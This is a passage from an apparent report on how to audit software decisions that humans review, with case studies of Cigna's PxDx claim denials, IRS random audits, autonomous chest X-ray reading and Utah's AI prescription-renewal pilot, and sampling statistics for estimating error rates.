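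These experiments used test cases, and doctors may be more careful with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This is some evidence against widespread copying, but it doesn't show how often physicians would catch a wrong assessment.

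### Rarely meeting an error

Reviewers can also miss errors when they have no suggestion to follow. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

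*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security staff. Their targets are very rare. For example, about three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

People may miss rare targets because they get into the habit of answering "nothing here" too quickly, or because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

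A reviewer who checks 20 decisions a day from software with a 1% error rate will encounter an error about once a week. Reading a loan file is different from searching an X-ray, so the miss rates from these experiments don't carry over directly. But if the effect is similar, reviewers of very accurate software will get little practice at finding errors and will be poorly prepared for a new fault. A large fault might restore their attention by making errors common, but a rise from 1% to 2% probably wouldn't.

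### Too little time or information

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how time pressure affected medical experts estimating the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. The experts gave their own estimate, then saw an AI's advice and could revise it. The study examined whether their revisions crossed a 25% threshold.

In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts reversed their judgment to follow the AI 67 times. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and turned a correct judgment into a wrong one in 38. Those 38 cases were about 7% of all assessments, and the rate was about the same with or without time pressure. But when the experts followed wrong advice, their estimates were further from the truth under time pressure than without it.

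The 7% understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 assessments include many in which the AI was right or the expert hadn't judged correctly to begin with. The result is only tentative evidence that hurry makes errors larger without making them more frequent, because the researchers had to discard some data and didn't run a formal statistical test on this question.

Extra time also can't make up for missing information, such as the weekly wages absent from Michigan's fraud files.

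### Cigna's PxDx reviews

The US health insurer Cigna uses software called PxDx to compare the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the combination isn't on an approved list, the claim goes to one of the company's doctors for denial. In 2023 ProPublica reported, from internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 in two months. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit," and former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files.

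Doing 300,000 reviews takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. At ten minutes each, it would take 50,000 hours, which is about two months of full-time work for 150 doctors. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the system's development, told ProPublica that reviewing every denial by hand would be inefficient and require many more doctors. The claims were typically for a few hundred dollars, and a conventional review could cost as much.

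This is a reasonable argument against a long review of every small claim, but it doesn't justify a review that has little chance of finding an error. If Cigna's doctors had spent the same 100 hours reviewing 300 randomly chosen denials, at 20 minutes each, they could have estimated the share of the software's denials that were wrong to within about six percentage points. Reviewing a sample wouldn't satisfy a law that requires a doctor to decide each case.

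Appeals were unlikely to make up for the missing checks, since Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to cover his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he needed the test to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer examined his medical record and found that the test had been necessary.

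Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a longer reply, it said that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost procedures, that the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it reviews, and that medical directors review those whose codes don't match. It described PxDx as simple sorting technology that uses no algorithms or artificial intelligence. It added that the review happens after treatment, and that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected diagnosis code.

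The 94% figure doesn't show how many of the other 6% Cigna was right to deny. It doesn't matter much whether code-matching counts as an algorithm, because the safeguard depends on what the doctor does either way. Some denials may have resulted from a mistake in the submitted code, so auditors would have to decide whether to count those as the insurer's errors.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge let part of the case proceed in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He rejected Cigna's reading of its insurance plans, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also wrote that doctors who allegedly spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't provide oversight. At that stage he had to assume that the patients'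 allegations were true, so he made no finding about what the doctors did. He found no genuine dispute that Cigna's PxDx algorithm had not reviewed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, and dismissed part of their case.

In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the California plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million members. The trial is scheduled for 30 November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

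### Hiding the software's answer

The most direct remedy for anchoring is blind review, in which reviewers record their own decision before they see the software's. The auditor should use that first decision even if the reviewer later changes it. In the tumour-cell experiment, experts had already committed to an estimate, but they still abandoned some correct ones after seeing the AI's output.

Blind review takes longer, because the reviewer has to decide the case from scratch. It also produces disagreements in which the reviewer is wrong and the software is right. Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 20 wrong, while a blind reviewer independently gets 5% wrong. The reviewer will disagree with 19 of the software's 20 errors, but also with 49 of its 980 correct decisions. Only 19 of the 68 disagreements are software errors. A third person therefore has to settle them,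 preferably without knowing which answer came from the software.

Reviewers can also guess what the software predicted from the case file, for example when it shows that a patient moved to intensive care minutes after an alert. To prevent this, the auditor would have to remove any record of what happened after the decision, which is easier for a loan application than for a hospital stay.

Evidence is mixed on whether it matters if reviewers see the AI's answer before or after forming their own. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both groups outperformed doctors who used conventional resources. But overall diagnostic performance doesn't reliably show how often doctors catch the AI's mistakes, so the trial doesn't weaken the case for blind audits.

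### Second readers and minimum times

If two reviewers each recognise 70% of errors and their misses are independent, together they will miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If both recognise the same 70%, the second reviewer adds nothing. Most pairs probably fall somewhere in between, especially if they had the same training.

Two separate readings also give a rough estimate of sensitivity. If the second reviewer finds 12 real errors and the first had found 9 of them, the first reviewer's sensitivity is about 75%. This estimate will be too high if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

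A minimum time per case prevents 1.2-second reviews, but a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else. Slowing reviewers down also may not help them find rare errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses of rare targets. Slowing responses didn't work, and neither did having people search in pairs. Each pair shared one search, however, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from two independent readings.

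The only method that worked was adding bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had found them. This also increased false alarms. A false alarm in an audit may require only a second look at a file, so it is less serious than one that leads to an unnecessary biopsy.

### Inserting known errors

Airport security software adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then reports whether the screener caught it. An auditor can similarly mix files with known errors into the files that reviewers check. This makes errors less rare and measures reviewers' sensitivity.

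Suppose the auditor inserts 20 wrong decisions, and reviewers catch 14. Their estimated sensitivity is 14 ÷ 20, or 70%. If they also found 7 real errors in the same period, the files they checked probably contained about 7 ÷ 0.7, or 10, real errors, so they missed about 3. If those files were a random 10% of all decisions, the organisation made about 100 wrong decisions.

With only 20 inserted errors, these estimates are rough:

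| Inserted errors caught | Estimated sensitivity | 95% interval | Real errors implied by 7 found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% | 8 to 15 |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% | 9 to 12 |

The last column accounts only for uncertainty about sensitivity. The count of 7 real errors is also subject to chance, and another sample of the same size could easily have produced 4 or 10.

Inserting even a modest number of known errors can reveal a large drop in care. In the earlier example of a lender whose number of decisions doubled, hurried reviewers caught 60% of errors instead of 80%, which made the lender's error reports look better. If the lender had inserted 35 known errors among the month's 1,000 checks and raised an alarm when reviewers caught 23 or fewer, it would have had about an 80% chance of noticing the drop and a less than 5% chance of a false alarm. The 35 files add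 little work and raise the share of checked files that contain an error from 2% to about 5%.

The auditor should confirm every error that reviewers report, because otherwise reviewers could score well by flagging everything. If they wrongly flag 1% of 1,000 correct decisions, they add 10 false errors to the count.

Inserted errors can also help the auditor find out why reviewers miss mistakes. The auditor could hide the software's answer for a random half of the inserted files. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors when the answer is hidden but only 60% when they can see it, anchoring on that answer is probably part of the problem. The auditor can test in the same way whether doubling the time per file or supplying extra documents helps. The auditor needs about 64 inserted errors in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, so a small team might need several months.

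It is less clear whether inserting errors makes reviewers better at finding real ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. That is a demanding comparison, because adding a second person roughly doubles the work.

### Whether inserted errors resemble real ones

The accuracy of the sensitivity estimate depends on how closely the inserted errors match the real ones. Suppose 10 of the 20 inserted errors are obvious, such as an income with an extra zero, and reviewers catch all of them. The other 10 are subtle, and reviewers catch 4. Their overall sensitivity is 70%, but if the software's real errors are all subtle, their sensitivity to those errors is closer to 40%. The 7 real errors they found would then imply about 17 or 18 in total.

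The organisation's own past errors, with names and dates changed, are probably the best source of realistic test cases. But somebody eventually noticed these errors, so they are likely to be easier to spot than average. Errors discovered through outcomes or an outside investigation are more useful than those that reviewers caught themselves. The auditor should report sensitivity separately for each kind of error, since the mix of real errors can change.

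Reviewers may learn to recognise the test files. If every test file comes from the same template, reviewers will catch nearly all of them and still approve real files without reading them. Telling staff that test files exist, without identifying them, seems fair and may keep staff alert. The test files also have to stay out of live systems, because a fictional lab result in a real patient's record could harm the patient.

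Even well-made test files can't include a kind of error that nobody has recognised. Michigan's agency would not have inserted fraud findings based on averaged wages as test errors, because it considered the method correct. So its reviewers could have caught every inserted error and still approved thousands of wrong findings.

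## Choosing which decisions to audit

Inserted errors measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, but an auditor still has to choose which real decisions they should review. The best choice depends on whether the auditor wants to estimate the error rate, find as many errors as possible, or learn about one particular failure.

Simple random selection gives every decision the same chance of being checked, which suits an auditor who wants to know the error rate. Stratified selection sorts decisions into groups, such as wards or types of loan, and draws at random from each, so the auditor can decide how many checks each group gets.

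In risk-targeted selection, reviewers check the decisions that seem most likely to be wrong. This finds the most errors per hour of work if the auditor is right about which decisions are risky. It also helps auditors look for a specific kind of error. For example, a hospital worried about missed lung cancers can review the X-rays of smokers who have recently lost weight.

Complaint-driven selection starts with decisions that someone has challenged. It can reveal kinds of error the auditor had not thought of, but only if the people affected can tell that something went wrong.

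### Two hundred checks

Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions in a month. 9,500 look routine, and 2% of them are wrong. The other 500 look doubtful, perhaps because documents are missing, and 20% of them are wrong. That makes 190 errors among the routine decisions and 100 among the doubtful ones. The auditors have time for 200 checks and recognise every error they see.

| How the auditor uses 200 checks | Routine | Doubtful | Errors found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
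|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All on doubtful decisions | 0 | 200 | 40 | No estimate |
| At random | About 190 | About 10 | 6 | 120 |
| Half on each group | 100 | 100 | 22 | 130 |
| Split for the most precise estimate | 174 | 26 | 9 | 110 |

Checking only doubtful decisions finds the most errors, but the auditor learns nothing about the 190 errors in routine decisions. If a new fault doubled those errors to 380, the audit's results would stay the same.

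The even split finds almost four times as many errors as simple random selection, and its estimate of the total is only slightly less precise, so it is a reasonable default for an organisation that wants to correct mistakes as well as count them. The most precise split gives each group checks in proportion to its size multiplied by √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the group's error rate. The auditor has to guess these rates beforehand, but a rough guess is usually good enough.

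### Weighting the results

With the even split, reviewers find 22 errors in 200 checks, or 11%, although only 2.9% of all decisions are wrong. The auditor deliberately checked too many doubtful decisions, and has to correct for that:

estimated wrong decisions = Σ *yᵢ* / *πᵢ*

The sum runs over the checked decisions. Here *yᵢ* is 1 if decision *i* was wrong and 0 if it was right, and *πᵢ* is the chance that the auditor's method would select it. A doubtful decision had a 100 in 500 chance of selection, so each error found in that group counts as 5. A routine decision had a 100 in 9,500 chance, so each error found in that group counts as 95. The estimated total is 20 × 5 + 2 × 95, or 290 wrong decisions. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It uses the same weighting as the earlier method for missing outcomes, but here the auditor sets the probabilities.

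A wrong decision with a 1 in 95 chance of selection adds 95 to the estimated number of errors if it is selected and nothing otherwise, so it adds 1 on average. Every other wrong decision also adds 1 on average, so the average estimate equals the true number of errors.

A decision with no chance of selection never adds to the estimate. If reviewers can't open the files of an office that made half of the routine errors, the estimate will average 195 instead of 290, however many files they check elsewhere. Reviewers also need to know each decision's chance of selection. If a reviewer picks whichever files stand out to her, nobody can say whether an error she finds should count as 5 or 95.

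An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one month. Reviewers can expect to find only two routine errors in 100 checks, and they have a 13% chance of finding none, which would make the estimate about 100. Pooling a year of such audits would cut the standard error of the monthly figure from 130 to about 40, if the error rates stayed the same.

Decisions that draw complaints can go into the same calculation if the auditor checks all of them, because each then has a selection chance of 1 and counts once. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 decisions draw complaints, and 60 of those are wrong. The auditor also checks a random 200 of the other 9,900 and finds 5 errors, each of which counts as 49.5. The estimate is about 308 errors, or 3%. Combining the two sets of checks without weighting them would give 65 errors in 300, or 22%.

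For language models that grade clinical text, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend analysing targeted high-risk samples separately from random ones. They also point out that reviewing only the cases where a model and a clinician disagree can miss mistakes that both made. Auditors therefore need a random sample of the agreements too.

### How tax authorities do it

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long run random audits alongside targeted ones. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes both. The IRS uses operational audits to collect unpaid tax, so it favours returns with high risk scores and examines only particular issues on them. For the National Research Program, it takes a stratified random sample and checks each return almost line by line.

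The research audits help to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time. The gap averaged $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. Because the research audits are a random sample, the IRS also uses their data to build one of the main risk scores for choosing operational audits. If the score were built only on returns it had already selected, the data would contain little about the kinds of evasion it overlooked.

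Revenue from targeted audits is a poor substitute for the random sample. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that audits brought in $6.5 billion in fiscal 2025, down from $10 billion the year before. By January 2026, the IRS had lost almost 10,000 of its auditing and collections staff. Fewer auditors usually collect less, whether or not taxpayers have become more honest.

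Random audits are expensive, and the IRS has cut them heavily. GAO reports that the IRS sampled about 45,000 returns for 2001, between 12,500 and 14,200 a year for 2007 to 2014, and 4,000 for 2021. The IRS selected only 1,500 for 2020 because the pandemic had left it with a backlog.

The current design resembles the even split. A model scores every return, and the IRS then draws 1,500 returns to measure misreporting across the whole population, giving every return a chance of selection. It draws another 2,500 from returns whose filers are most likely to owe a lot more tax, concentrating on high-risk and high-income returns.

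Nobody yet knows how well this works. The IRS has written a plan to evaluate the design, but GAO reports that by May 2025 officials had paused work on a process for validating the models, citing competing priorities. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that staff cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled people to support its AI tools. The published estimates are also old. Johnson writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the IRS has delayed its 2025 update, and that the 2022 projection relies partly on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016.

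Tax examiners miss errors too. The IRS corrects for this by comparing what different examiners find on similar returns, estimating what the best examiner would have found, and scaling up the results, so it doesn't need to insert errors of its own. According to GAO, this raised the estimate of individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, which implies that examiners found about 52% of the money. The correction can't account for evasion that every examiner misses, and it could overshoot if some examiners wrongly report violations.

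### One sample for two purposes

Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, tested whether a single sample of returns could be used both to find unpaid tax and to estimate its total. They simulated this with research audits of returns from 2006 to 2014, which they treated as the whole population. Each year the program chose 600 returns from more than 10,000, and the results became available a year later.

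In adaptive bin sampling, a model first predicts how much extra tax each return owes. The program groups returns with similar predictions, gives groups with higher predictions a higher chance of selection, and draws at random within the chosen group. One setting controls how strongly it favours high predictions. Another can set a minimum chance for each group. This matters because a return with a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection counts 1,000 times in the estimate if it is drawn, so a single return can change the estimate substantially.

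| Selection method | Unpaid tax found | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions, plus some random picks | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bins, highest-revenue version | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
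| Adaptive bins, steadier version | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

All four targeted methods found more than three times as much unpaid tax as random selection, and the differences among the four could be due to chance. The second and third methods give biased estimates of the total because they use the model's predictions, including predictions for returns that nobody audited.

Henderson and colleagues consider such bias unacceptable for many public agencies and prefer the adaptive method, though their own results make that choice less clear-cut. Counting both bias and random variation, the steadier adaptive version was typically off by about 25%, compared with about 19% for always choosing the highest predictions. Adding some random picks to the highest predictions reduced the error to about 10%, which was better than a fully random sample.

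The case for an unbiased estimate is stronger over several years, because random variation partly cancels out when an agency averages its results, while a bias can recur every year. An agency also can't tell how large the bias is unless it audits some returns at random. The earlier method of correcting surrogate labels with a random sample might combine the steadiness of a model's estimates with protection against bias, but Henderson and colleagues didn't test that.

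The random audits put many people through a demanding examination for little or no gain, since more than half found less than $200. This objection matters less for most automated decisions, because a reviewer can usually check a loan or an insurance claim from the file without involving the customer.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Software can now separate normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones, and *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses letting it report the normal ones without a radiologist. This is attractive in the UK, which has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs. UK rules currently forbid it because a person has to sign off each report, although one such product, Oxipit's, has a European CE mark. Studies reviewed in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* suggest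 that software could clear about 42% of chest X-rays by itself.

Hospitals commonly compare the results of X-ray-reading software with radiologists' reports, which can be very efficient. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software and radiologists disagreed on 5,289 of 25,104 X-rays. An outside radiologist reviewed all the disagreements in under five hours and found 47 X-rays on which the original report had missed something clinically relevant. But nobody reviewed the 19,815 X-rays on which the two agreed, so the reports may have missed relevant findings on more than 47 X-rays.

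If software reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, there is no radiologist's report to compare, so these discrepancy audits can't be done. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software classified as normal. They doubt that incident reports would be enough, because staff rarely report problems with medical devices.

Suppose a hospital group takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year, of which 30,000 show an abnormality. If the software detects 97.8% of these, the average in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification*, it misses 660. If it clears 45,000 X-rays, about 1.5% of those are abnormal, so radiologists checking a random sample of 500 cleared X-rays would expect to find about 7 abnormal ones. Finding 7 would suggest that the software had missed roughly 300 to 1,300 abnormal X-rays. Radiologists report all the X-rays that the software doesn't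 clear, so the group also knows that about 29,340 abnormal ones were not cleared. It can therefore estimate the software's sensitivity at roughly 96% to 99%.

Reporting only the share of cleared X-rays that were normal could be misleading. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes software that was right about 99.7% of the X-rays it rated as free of a collapsed lung. The sample of 346 X-rays included only four collapsed lungs, and the software missed one of them.

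The reviewers are a harder problem because they may be less sensitive than the software they are checking. Estimates of radiologists' sensitivity on chest X-rays range from 53.6% to 95.5%, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification*. If radiologists recognise 70% of the abnormalities the software missed, then finding 7 means it missed about 10. Later CT scans and cancer diagnoses could reveal some of those the radiologists didn't recognise, but patients who get a CT scan aren't typical, so cases found this way belong in a separate targeted sample.

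The hospital also has to define "normal" before the audit, because otherwise an auditor can't tell a software error from a disagreement about what counts as normal. Nash and colleagues note that there is no agreed definition, and that an old change in an elderly patient's lungs may count as normal in one study and not in another.

They also worry that radiologists who see only abnormal X-rays will lose their sense of what normal looks like, and suggest giving them some normal ones. The audit sample could serve this purpose too. If the hospital mixes it unlabeled into radiologists' ordinary work, they won't know which X-rays the software has cleared, so the review will be blind.

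### Who draws the sample

An operator who can predict which decisions auditors will check can improve those and neglect the rest. Suppose an insurer knows that auditors look only at denials of claims above $5,000. Its managers may give those claims to their most experienced staff, even if they don't intend to cheat. The measured error rate will fall, but people with smaller claims will be no better off.

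Reviewers shouldn't choose the cases either. In *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, 30 radiologists checked software that detects bleeding in the brain. The paper says they "randomly selected" scans from a shared list, but also that they would have chosen from clients whose systems they could log in to. Scans from hospitals whose systems few of them could access were probably less likely to be checked, and nobody can calculate by how much. Busy reviewers who choose their own cases may also prefer short files.

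It is safer for the operator to hand over a complete list of the month's decisions once they are final. Someone outside the operating team can then draw the sample by computer and keep a record so that others can repeat it.

The auditor shouldn't substitute other cases for files that go missing, because badly handled cases may be the ones with lost files. Suppose reviewers obtain 190 of the 200 files in a simple random sample and find 4 errors. The error rate in the full sample is between 2%, if all 10 missing decisions were right, and 7%, if they were all wrong.

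The list also has to include cases where the system took no action, such as patients who triggered no alert. Even a list of every score may leave out patients the software never scored, so an auditor can draw from the hospital's admission records instead. Refused loan applicants belong on the list too, although their outcomes stay unknown unless the lender approves some of them.

When a language model is used to block unsafe text, Abou Mrad and colleagues want auditors to sample the text it rejected as well as the text it allowed, because blocking a correct instruction can also harm a patient.

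### Small groups

Suppose 300 of a hospital's 10,000 decisions concern children. A random sample of 200 will include about 6 of them, too few to learn much. The auditor can instead reserve 50 checks for children and spread the other 150 over the remaining 9,700 decisions. To estimate the hospital's overall error rate, the auditor then counts each error in a child's case as 6 errors and any other error as about 65. If 2% of decisions are wrong in both groups, the standard error of that estimate is only about 12% higher than with the random sample.

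Even if reviewers find no errors in fifty checks of children's cases, the true error rate for children could be as high as about 6%. The auditor can get a larger sample by pooling checks from several months, much as the IRS began combining three years of research audits in 2006. But pooling makes sudden changes harder to see. If a fault starts in the last of three equal periods, the pooled error rate rises by only a third as much as the rate for that period.

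Cutting the total number of checks can make estimates for small groups much less precise. The IRS's audit sample used to include more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for people with low earnings. Under the new design, it has included fewer than 500 a year, according to GAO. Other things being equal, that more than doubles the margin of error for an estimate about this group.

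The IRS is considering filling such gaps with results from operational audits. It chose those returns because they looked suspicious and examined only some of the entries on them, so it would have to correct for both. Weighting can correct for the selection if the IRS knows each return's chance of being chosen, but it can't recover errors in entries that nobody examined.

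## Setting the audit rate and changing it over time

A rule for choosing cases leaves open how many to check and when to change that number. An obvious plan is to check every decision at first and fewer once the software has a good record. Utah agreed to a plan like this for software that renews prescriptions, in a pilot that began around the start of 2026.

### Utah's prescription pilot

The software comes from Doctronic, a telehealth company. A patient proves who she is, photographs the label of a medicine she already takes, and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and changes in her health. The software looks up her record of dispensed prescriptions, then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

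The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets the audit rate. Despite the word "draft" in its heading, it carries signatures from October 2025. It has three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
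| Three | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* put the first threshold at 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which doesn't match the signed text but is close to the current rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state changed the rule so that each group of drugs advances separately after its own 250. The office must also approve each move to phase two.

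Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10% sample. This conflicts with the agreement, and the state's list of changes doesn't mention a move to sampling, so a full review afterwards is probably still required.

Counting renewals by drug group is better than counting them all together, because the first 250 overall might include 200 for blood pressure and only 3 for blood thinners, which is almost no evidence about blood thinners. If the groups are the nine drug classes in the agreement's list, doctors will review at least 2,250 renewals before every group has advanced.

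The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no figure that the software must reach. It also has no rule for returning to full review if the monthly sample turns up errors. The state can change or end the pilot at any time, so it could order full review again, but only after someone noticed the problem and decided to act.

The agreement schedules the review of clinical outcomes last, in phase three, and requires it once a year. But the agreement lasts only 12 months, and Doctronic has to request any extension at least 30 days before it ends. The state could therefore have to decide whether to extend the agreement before the first outcome review.

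### What the doctors agreed with

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. Out of every 1,000 requests, the software recommended renewing 720 and passed 280 to a doctor. The first doctor to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91%, or about 655. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 65 or so. A second doctor reviewed those and accepted about two-thirds. In total, at least one doctor accepted 97% of the recommended renewals.

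The 91% is a better figure to watch than the 97% cited in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), which calls the results "very reasonable". Second doctors saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the software, so their reviews could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If they had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first doctors accepted, they would probably have questioned some of those too.

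Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals, judging each one on the information the software had gathered. If the software had failed to ask about a recent fall, the doctor would have had no reason to ask either. Utah later told its medical board, in slides titled *Healthcare AI*, that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other, and that an independent evaluation had begun. A fair comparison of these agreement rates needs two doctors to review the same randomly chosen cases without seeing the software's answer.

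Doctors agreed with 69% of the software's decisions to refer a case to them and considered the other 31% too cautious. The state welcomed this caution in a new system, which seems reasonable, but each unnecessary referral can delay a patient's medicine.

None of these percentages shows whether a patient's blood pressure stayed under control, whether her kidneys got worse, or whether she took the pills. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. But a patient who has a bleed may not connect it with a prescription renewal, let alone report it to a state office. The same page says the state had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

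Collecting those outcomes will be difficult. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that a dispensing record leaves out laboratory results, blood pressure readings and new diagnoses, which matter most in chronic disease, the pilot's focus. The office still recommended encouraging patients to share their full medical records rather than requiring them to. One of its reasons was that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could shut them out. That is a good reason, but it means outcomes will probably be missing most often for the patients the pilot is most meant to help.

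The office also points out that busy clinics often renew prescriptions without much review, so an outcome audit should compare Doctronic's patients with similar people who renewed in the usual way, including those who ran out of medicine while waiting.

### The medical board's objection

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the launch. They argued that every refill needs a new clinical assessment, because patients who keep refilling without one may spend months or years on outdated treatment.

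The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argues that the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. This argument is strong for phase one but weak for the later phases. It also doesn't fully address the board's point, because a doctor who approves a refill today doesn't learn how the patient is doing a year later.

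Outside critics had a similar complaint. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of an article from March, found no plans for independent evaluation or for publishing results. The state has since published results and started an independent evaluation. It also set up a joint working group with the board and removed two drugs, flecainide and butalbital, from the list.

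In May the office proposed fixed dates for checking patients on riskier drugs. A patient on the blood thinner apixaban would first get a 30-day supply, then see a doctor at about day 90 to have their kidney function checked, and have a doctor's review twice a year after that. A patient on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would see a doctor at day 60 and then every three months. These visits would address part of the board's objection and give auditors outcomes on known dates. Patients who miss their visits may be the ones doing worst, so an auditor should follow up a random sample of them.

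Seven months into the partnership, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. Its first term runs to October 2026, and the state has to make a new decision for it to continue.

Utah has since used the same three steps for a riskier kind of decision. Software from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne creams, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions for the next 500 daily after the software has issued them, and then check a weekly sample. A wrong acne cream usually does less harm than a wrong blood thinner, so the smaller numbers are defensible. But even if doctors find no errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be up to 3%.

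### Letting the results set the rate

Utah's plans fix the number of full checks in advance. In 1943 Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a plan for factories in which the number depends on the results. It works the same way for decisions. Reviewers check every decision until *i* in a row are correct, then check only a random fraction *f*. When they find an error, they go back to checking everything.

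Suppose *i* is 250, *f* is 5%, and the software gets a share *p* of its decisions wrong, here 1%. Each error resets the count, so a run of 250 correct decisions takes longer than 250 decisions to complete. The average is (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁱ) ÷ (*p*(1 − *p*)ⁱ), or 1,134. Reviewers then check one decision in 20 until they find an error, which takes 1 ÷ (*fp*), or 2,000 decisions on average, and they check 100 of those. Over the whole cycle they check 1,234 of 3,134 decisions, or 39%. In general:

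long-run share checked = *f* ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)ⁱ)

| Error rate | Average decisions in a spell of full checking | Long-run share checked | Wrong decisions that get through, per 10,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 284 | 6% | 9 |
| 0.5% | 500 | 16% | 42 |
| 1% | 1,134 | 39% | 61 |
| 2% | 7,756 | 89% | 22 |

The last column assumes that reviewers check decisions before they take effect and correct every error they find. It peaks at about 61 and then falls, because reviewers of bad software almost always have to keep checking every decision. An operator can therefore limit uncorrected errors to about 0.6% without knowing how good the software is, which no fixed audit rate below 100% can do.

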